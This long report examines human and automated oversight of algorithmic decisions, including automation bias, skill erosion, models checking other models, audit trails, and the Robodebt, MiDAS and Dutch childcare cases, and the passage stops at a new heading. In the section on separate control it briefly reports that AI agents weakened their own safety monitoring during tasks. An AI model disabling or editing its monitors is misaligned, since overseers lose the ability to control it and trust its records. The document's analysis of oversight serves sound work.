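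*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. One AI system discriminated and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

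If a system rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of equally qualified men, each rejection can look reasonable by itself, so even a careful reviewer who sees one file at a time can't detect the disparity. It appears only when somebody compares several hundred decisions. Gaube and colleagues assign this task to a separate layer of oversight that works with data from many decisions over days or weeks.

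Green cites the call workers in Allegheny County as an exception to the discouraging evidence. Unlike most people in these experiments, they had information the tool lacked. Having such information probably matters more than whether the overseer is a professional.

### Unchecked output and fines

Some staff skip the check altogether. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) describes a survey of multinational companies in which 40% of compliance teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without an expert's review. *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) adds that teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do them. The two articles appeared within a month of each other and may well describe the same survey. Its likely source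 is Enhesa, a supplier of regulatory information whose count of new rules Wright quotes.

The link between unchecked AI guidance and fines is a correlation. A chemicals company with plants in 30 countries has more rules to follow than a software firm with one office, less time to check each of them, and more inspectors who could fine it, so it would have more fines even if its AI guidance were perfect. A badly run company may both skip checks and break rules for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of the fines may concern conduct from before the company used AI. "Three times as likely" could mean 3% compared with 1%, or 45% compared with 15%. To show that checking prevents fines, researchers would need to follow similar teams over time, or trace particular fines to AI guidance that nobody had checked. If Enhesa did run the survey, it has a commercial interest in the result, because unchecked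 AI guidance competes with what it sells.

### Green's case against relying on sign-off

Legislators have mostly assumed that human oversight works. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and most of these concern risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term precisely.

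Green argues that no good evidence supports any of these approaches. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person click to approve each one. Officials with discretion often use it badly. "Meaningful" oversight usually requires much the same as the ICO's test, but explanations meant to help people understand a system can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. This matters for language models, which can write a persuasive explanation for any proposal. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

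Green's second argument is political. He thinks these policies give false reassurance, because a government can answer any complaint about a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for classifying job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case a reminder to be careful is not enough protection.

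The official who makes the final decision also gets blamed when it is wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The investigators had failed to check the match. But the chief had chosen a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time, and Green argues that this makes him and the suppliers more responsible than the detective on the case.

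Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. An agency that plans to rely on human overseers must show that they can do the job, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool. It must also keep monitoring them after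 launch.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency may use the algorithm. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The proposal puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, and an agency that ran the experiments would learn whether its reviewers leave 54 errors or 30. Its drawback is that Green demands evidence before an algorithm may assist an official, but not before an official may continue to decide alone. Most of the bail judges in the large mid-Atlantic city made worse predictions than the tool they overruled. If a city kept such a tool out of court while it collected evidence, defendants would remain subject to the judges' errors.

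Public approval may also fail to protect the people affected by a system. A council could approve a harsh fraud detector for welfare claimants because most voters don't claim welfare. The written report could become a formality that falsely reassures the public, as the official's signature does now, especially if the agency or its supplier designs the experiments. Suppliers also now replace language models every few months, so an agency that spends a year testing how staff work with one version may get approval for a product that its supplier no longer sells.

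Green's second stage doesn't transfer directly to companies, because they have no voters, but a bank could still use the first. Its board or audit committee could refuse to count human sign-off as a safeguard until someone shows, with the bank's own analysts and cases, that sign-off reduces errors.

### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people struggle to oversee automated systems. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions by working out the answer themselves if the computer decides better than they do. And because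 they no longer run the plant, they slowly lose the skills they need in an emergency, when the work is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained before it was automated. The analyst with 120 proposals likewise relies on the five years she spent investigating alerts by hand, and she knows that festival takings don't arrive in identical amounts. A colleague hired after the bank bought the tool has only ever read its conclusions.

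*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm whose accountants relied for years on software to keep track of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, they found they could no longer do the work properly themselves. The software had worked well enough that staff stopped thinking about what it did and managers saw no need to maintain the skill, so nobody noticed the loss while it was happening. One firm can't show how common this is, but it does show that an organisation can lose a skill without any visible sign until it needs it.

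Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in medicine, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, and the comparison covered only three months on either side of the introduction.

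A fall that quick is surprising, and it may have causes other than AI. The total number of examinations at the centres, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired. The study also didn't assign patients at random to the periods before and after. The result is a reason to run a proper trial, but for now it is only weak evidence that a few months with AI make experienced doctors worse.

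Language models may also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill needed to check what an AI has written. Some participants who asked the assistant for explanations, not just code, did much better. A company's rules on how trainees use AI tools may therefore matter as much as its decision to allow them.

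### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the tool's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this by asking 199 people which ingredient to swap to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one version participants had to decide before they saw the advice, in another they had to wait for it, and in a third ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with only showing the advice and an explanation. The most effective designs were also the least popular, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. Green and Chen also found that making a preliminary judgement helped.

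Judging first removes most of the savings because the reviewer has to do the full investigation. The bank could require it for a random 5% of alerts. For every 1,000 alerts, that means 50 investigations, or a little over eight hours' work at ten minutes each. Analysts would stay in practice, and the bank could look more closely at each case where they disagreed with the tool. Similarly, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

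Planting errors for reviewers to find addresses the problem that real errors are rare. Airport scanners add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then show the screener a message that the threat was fictional. In a 2007 follow-up to their experiment on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so it can also produce more false alarms. The bank would have to count false alarms as well as the errors its analyst catches, or it might train the analyst to overturn 4% of sound decisions.

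A bank can measure how well an analyst checks automated proposals by planting wrong ones among them. If it plants 20 and she catches six, her estimated catch rate is 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The bank would need to combine results from several months or several analysts before drawing conclusions. Whoever plants the errors must remove any she misses before they take effect. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

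A time floor prevents the reviewer from approving a case before a set number of minutes has passed. The waiting version in Buçinca's experiment offers some support for this, but an analyst can wait without reviewing the case. A floor is more useful as a limit on workload. If every proposal needs ten minutes, one analyst can handle 42 a day, and a queue of 120 needs three analysts. A bank that won't hire that many didn't have enough staff to do the checks it claimed to do.

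Most organisations that audit sign-off probably look at overrides, since these stand out and already have a written explanation. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer overrides the tool 34 times, 15 times rightly and 19 times wrongly. An audit of every override would find her 19 wrong overrides but none of the 35 tool errors she approved. She would also learn that her decisions are checked only when she disagrees with the tool. The bank should therefore audit a random sample of agreements as well. A sample of 100 would contain between three and four errors on average.

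It can also make disagreement easier. Suppose the analyst can send any doubtful proposal to a senior colleague with one click, and the colleague does the writing. If the colleague rejects 15 of her 19 wrong overrides and mistakenly rejects three of her 15 good ones, total errors fall from 54 to 42, and he has to read only 34 files.

If the audits show that sign-off still adds errors, the bank can spend the same hours investigating fewer cases thoroughly. Approving 1,000 proposals at three and a half minutes each takes about 58 hours, enough to investigate 350 of them properly. A random 350 would include about 17 or 18 of the tool's 50 errors. If an analyst with enough time caught 80% of those and wrongly overturned only 0.5% of the sound decisions, about 38 errors would remain. She would do better if the bank could tell her which cases were riskiest. Spot checks would fail the ICO's test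 for decisions such as freezing an account. For closed alerts, though, thorough checks on a third of the cases could catch more errors than a quick look at every case.

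## Automated checks on automated decisions

A bank that can't hire enough analysts to check its alert tool could have a second tool check the first. Checking 1,000 proposals at ten minutes each takes an analyst about 167 hours. A language model can check them overnight without fatigue, and repeat the job whenever the bank changes its rules. Hurried analysts catch few errors, so even a mediocre second tool could do better.

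*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes using one language model to check another as already a default method of AI oversight, because models are cheap, fast and plentiful and human reviewers are not. The method relies on the two models failing on different cases, but people rarely test whether they do. If both models wrongly clear a money launderer, the result looks the same as when both correctly clear an innocent customer.

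### How much a second check catches

Suppose each tool misses a share p of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is r. If r is 0, knowing that one tool missed a fault gives no clue about whether the other did. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each tool misses 10% of faults, one tool alone misses 100 out of 1,000. Adding the second tool cuts that to 10 when r is 0, but only to 55 when r is 0.5.

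Two tools rarely have the same error rate. When they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of faults, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)). The table applies it to a first tool that misses 10% of faults.

| Second tool | Share it misses | Correlation with the first | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Equally accurate, similar | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
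| Less accurate, less similar | 20% | 0.3 | 5.6% |
| More accurate, similar | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% |

A bank that chose the third tool over the second for variety would gain nothing, because the third tool's own errors would cancel out the benefit.

A second tool also adds false alarms. If each tool wrongly flags 2% of lawful transactions and their errors are independent, the bank will investigate nearly 4% of lawful transactions if it checks everything that either tool flags. The less the tools' errors coincide, the fewer unlawful transactions the bank misses, but the more false alarms it has to clear.

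To estimate r, the bank needs cases with known answers, so it could plant 200 faults and run both tools on them. If each tool misses 20 faults, independent tools would have about two misses in common. If they have 11 in common, r is 0.5.

### Models make similar mistakes

Published estimates of the correlation between models' errors are well above zero. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

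Many of those sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable minority readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. People's errors also coincide, though less often. Kohli estimated that human panels of about the same size were equivalent to four to six independent votes.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer was often outvoted. A compliance department that asks five models whether a rule applies could therefore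 mistake a common misreading for a consensus.

In forecasting, the correlation may be higher still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put the average correlation between three models' errors at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. It measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, so the figure can't be used directly in the formula for misses. But it suggests that one risk score may be a poor check on another.

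More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their mistakes coincide more. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, shows that no method of voting or choosing between models can succeed on the cases that all of them get wrong. It also shows that correlations between pairs understate how often a whole group fails together, so a bank with ten tools can't use those correlations alone to calculate the risk that all ten will fail at once.

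The obvious remedy is to buy the second tool from another developer, but the evidence for this is mixed. Gorbett et al. asked whether such a pairing reduces shared errors among 15 openly available models.

A simple classifier extracted each model's verdict on a claim from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as their similarity.

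Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports a more encouraging result from a test with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from using two different models. The study is small, and Song had to exclude one set of records of uncertain origin.

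### Models that favour their own work

A model is an especially poor choice to check its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Answer quality can't explain the difference, because both rankings are of the same answers.

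Strict criteria don't stop models from favouring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge answers against requirements that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas. When an answer broke a requirement, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. Committees of models reduced the bias without eliminating it.

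How a company sets up the check also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier step in a conversation than when it appeared in a new one. So if a bank ends each investigation by asking the same model whether it is sure, the check is weak. The bank should at least run the check in a new session, and preferably with another model.

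### An auditor that reads only the reports

Even an independent model can repeat another's mistake if it relies on what the other wrote. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this with six AI agents in an invented supply chain. The agents handled the certification of raw materials, manufacturing, inspection, freight, and deliveries to a distributor and then a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each agent reported what it found and, if it raised an alarm, where it thought the problem began. A different model then acted as auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered.

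Arslan had registered a different hypothesis before collecting the data, that telling agents they shared responsibility would make them worse at raising the alarm and that this effect would grow with the number of companies in the chain. The data did not support it for either of the two models that ran the chain.

The auditor's results were more striking. The table gives its accuracy when GPT-4.1 Mini ran the chain.

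| What the auditor received | No agent named the true origin | An agent named the true origin |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reports | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The reports without the suspected origin | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

When no agent had named the true origin, the auditor's accuracy with the reports was far below the 20% expected from guessing. It nearly always adopted one of the agents' wrong suggestions. Deleting only the line with the suspected origin raised its accuracy by 41.2 percentage points. When an agent had been right, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, because the auditor lost a useful clue.

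Whether to hide the conclusion therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Given these two effects, hiding it improves overall accuracy once the agents miss the true origin in more than about 26% of cases, and here they missed it in 59.5%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the chain, they missed it in about 27%, and hiding the conclusion made almost no difference to overall accuracy. In that chain, the reports were a better guide than the original documents when an agent had been right.

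Arslan also gave the auditor cases with no defect. In all 7,996 cases where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor correctly accused nobody. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of cases for one chain model and 62.6% for the other.

The stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had the same weakness. Deleting the conclusion raised their accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points where the agents were wrong. The gain was larger in a second setting, a chain of software suppliers, where the deletion had no clear downside. Both settings are synthetic, with one planted defect per faulty case, and Arslan classes the main deletion analysis as exploratory. Real files are messier, and newer models may do better. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the format of a report can disable a check, because the auditor's model and the rest of the report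 stayed the same.

At the bank, a second tool that receives only the first tool's note about a street festival would have as little to check as the analyst did. It should assess the original files itself before it receives the proposal.

### Limiting what the second tool can overturn

A second tool can also spoil sound decisions, as human reviewers do. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared two ways of limiting the damage. One model proposed a policy from seven options. The policy had to be the best for the group among those that protected a particular person's interests. A reviewer model could recommend a different option. Under free override, its recommendation always took effect. Under an "evidence gate", it took effect only if the reviewer correctly documented that the proposal broke the protection rule and that the replacement did not. A program checked this record against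 the data.

When they could override freely, each of the two models tested replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. With the gate, neither replaced any, because no valid record can show a violation that didn't happen. The gate also lost few of the reviewer's good corrections to proposals that did break the rule, which is the more useful finding. It lost none in the policy task. In a second task, about choosing public projects, it lost 2.1 percentage points for one model and none for the other.

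The gate led to worse results when a proposal obeyed the rule but wasn't the best option, because the reviewer could not replace it with a better one. In the public projects task, these cases ended with the best option less often than under free override, by 51.0 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

Ali also gave the reviewer an explicit option to keep the proposal. One model then kept all 48 correct proposals, and the other replaced all 48. Telling a model to leave sound decisions alone therefore does not remove the need to test how that model responds. Both models were small and openly available, and the tasks had answers that a program could compute, so the error rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

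An evidence gate works for oversight rules that a program can check. The second tool could reopen a closed alert by citing a payment to a person on a sanctions list, which the program would look up. The tool could not use the gate to stop the location map, because no program can check that "the map works better with more people on it" isn't a compelling reason. The company would have to send that disagreement to a person.

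### Original evidence, separate control and a record

Human auditors already address these problems by confirming balances with the bank itself and reporting to the board instead of to the managers they check. A checking tool can work the same way if it retrieves transactions and documents from the original systems, not from the first tool's summary, and if the department running the first tool doesn't choose the checking tool, write its instructions or decide which disagreements to investigate.

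A tool under review should have no permission to edit its monitor or the records that the monitor uses. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Those records form an audit trail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines this as a chronological record of technical events and human decisions that reveals any tampering. The paper illustrates the need for one with an invented bank chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model the customer used, what instructions and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone had made an emergency change. Companies often scatter this information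 across configuration files, software logs and emails. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Ojewale and colleagues also want approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them in the same record.

For a closed money-laundering alert, the audit trail should include the documents each tool received, both tools' answers and which tool answered first. An investigator could then see whether the second tool had reached its answer before it received the first tool's proposal. The trail should keep the tools' explanations separate from the evidence.

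## Automation to save money in public agencies

A second tool costs money, and so do the staff who review cases where it disagrees with the first. Several governments have instead automated oversight to spend less on checking and recover more money from the people they check. The best-documented cases are in welfare agencies, and the most thoroughly investigated is Australia's Robodebt.

### How Robodebt replaced the compliance officer

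Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight and receive less if they earn above a set amount. The Department of Human Services had for years compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch alone did not prove an overpayment, so the department passed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

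In 2015 the department proposed to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old pace that would have taken 43 years. The budget package that included the plan was meant to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through this measure, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. A royal commission, which is a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces its overview.

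Under the new process, software compared the two sets of figures and told the recipient to explain any mismatch online. If she didn't respond, or her answer didn't resolve it, the software spread her income evenly over the period her employer had given, which was often the whole year. It treated the result as her actual income each fortnight, worked out how much less benefit she should have received, and billed her for the difference, often with a 10% penalty.

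This shifted the burden of proof from officers, who previously had to establish that a debt existed, to recipients, who now had to disprove it. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some former recipients had moved and never saw the letter.

The department also deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that officers weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention"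 in calculating debts during the online phase.

### A debt made by averaging

Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight working in a warehouse for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then stops work and receives benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. In this simplified system, recipients can earn 150 dollars a fortnight before their benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar.

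Averaging her annual income of 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars a fortnight. That is 350 dollars over the allowance, which would have reduced her benefit by 175 dollars a fortnight. She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of 2,275 dollars for her 13 fortnights on benefit. With the 10% penalty, the government demands 2,502.50 dollars.

The table compares her with a claimant who really did hide her wages.

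| | Honest student | Claimant who hid her wages |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights off benefit | Earns $1,000 in each | Earns nothing |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | Earns nothing | Earns $1,000 in each and reports none of it |
| Income for the year | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| True overpayment | $0 | $5,525 |
| Debt according to averaging | $2,275 | $2,275 |

Averaging overcharges the honest student and undercharges the dishonest claimant by more than half. More sophisticated software could not have distinguished the two using only their yearly totals, because the totals don't show when they earned the money. A compliance officer could have found out by asking the employer. If the employer had given the tax office the exact dates of the student's job, even averaging would have put all her income in the right fortnights and found no debt.

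Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

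### Warnings inside and outside the government

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In November 2014 one of its officials, David Mason, wrote that the department would not support the plan because averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's in-house lawyers also doubted that averaging was legal. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later left out averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

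The pilots that year were another warning, because only about 40% of recipients made contact. The commission concluded that if this pattern continued, 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. The department had not properly evaluated the pilots when it expanded the online system in September 2016, from about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. Its managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved.

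Newspapers soon reported many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom first heard about them from debt collectors. The press also reported a young man's suicide, and the commission later learned of several suicides among people the scheme had billed. Ministers responded to the coverage by defending the scheme and attacking its critics.

Several outside checks could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that the process had since changed. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 accepted that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers used it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

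Members of an administrative tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging income couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases, didn't appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the government draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

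Two recipients forced the government to address the legal question by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. But in September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It settled the second case with a court declaration that averages alone were insufficient.

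### Who paid for Robodebt

The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of 1.751 billion dollars. The commission put the total cost of running and unwinding the scheme at 971.4 million dollars, or about 565.2 million after savings. The responsible minister read out these figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme was meant to provide most of a 1.7 billion dollar saving, but it lost money even before the latest compensation.

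Part of the forecast was wrong for reasons unrelated to the law. The planners saw hundreds of thousands of unexplained mismatches in past years and assumed that each was worth pursuing. But compliance officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files from each of those years, and those files had probably yielded most of the money. The online system was also supposed to replace staff, but the department had to hire many temporary workers to answer questions about it.

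People billed by the scheme received about 112 million dollars in 2022 from a first class action. They appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another 475 million dollars in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal and administrative costs could add 73.5 million, which would bring the government's net loss to about 1.1 billion. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment will be roughly 3,800 dollars. The law firm handling the claims expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

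Sanctions on individuals also came slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who together accounted for 25 of the breaches. Both had left, so neither faced a penalty, but they must disclose the findings if asked when seeking government work in the next five years. For the four officials still employed, the recommended sanctions included reprimands, fines and demotions. One of the four retired before the sanction took effect.

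The royal commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose investigators concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. They found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from the inquiry would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

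The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Where agencies automate decisions, it recommended a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of the process, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also suggested a public body to audit automated decisions. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that such reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons governments build these systems. The recommended audit body might have found the faulty income averaging within months, but it could not have made ministers value accurate debts over savings.

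### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to replace old technology, reduce costs and catch more fraud. The agency cut about a third of its staff around the same time. The system compared claims with employers' wage records and, like Robodebt, could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the quarter, including weeks in which she had earned nothing. It then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

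The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate shows that staff involvement provides little protection when people who don't respond are treated as guilty.

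Programmers could fix the design faults that made the system spread the earnings and send messages to abandoned accounts, but the penalty was a matter of policy. Michigan law let the agency demand four times the overpayment, plus interest, and collect it from wages and tax refunds. A correct calculation would have reduced the number of people who faced that penalty, but it would not have shown that any of them had meant to deceive the agency, as fraud requires.

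Lawyers for the unemployed exposed the errors, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 led the agency to stop purely automated findings that August. The state refunded about 21 million dollars. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court let claimants sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another 20 million, but some claimants had already gone bankrupt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

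In the Netherlands, software played a smaller part. Dutch parents receive money in advance to help pay for childcare. In 2013 a television programme exposed gangs that collected benefits in the names of Bulgarians who didn't live in the Netherlands, and politicians demanded a crackdown that would pay for itself. The tax authority used a statistical model to score applications and sent the riskiest to officials for review. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the officials weren't told why a score was high.

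The rule that officials applied next was the main reason families were ruined. Parents have to pay part of the childcare costs. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid the last 200 euros of a 1,000-euro contribution might have to repay a whole year's benefit of 10,000 euros. Officials believed that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to hundreds of families at once, without needing an algorithm, because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare.

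In the Dutch affair, the tax authority would have discriminated less in choosing whom to investigate if engineers had removed citizenship from the model, but the rule would still have ruined parents over small gaps in their paperwork. The affair therefore supports only the limited claim that biased automated scoring determines who suffers first from a harsh policy.

As in Australia, a government lawyer had warned her superiors. Sandra Palmen advised in 2017 that the tax authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists kept asking questions until December 2020, when a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the next month. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million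 euros for its use of nationality, but prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. Taxpayers are funding compensation of at least 30,000 euros for each affected parent, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 affected parents by 2025.

### British families who had supposedly emigrated

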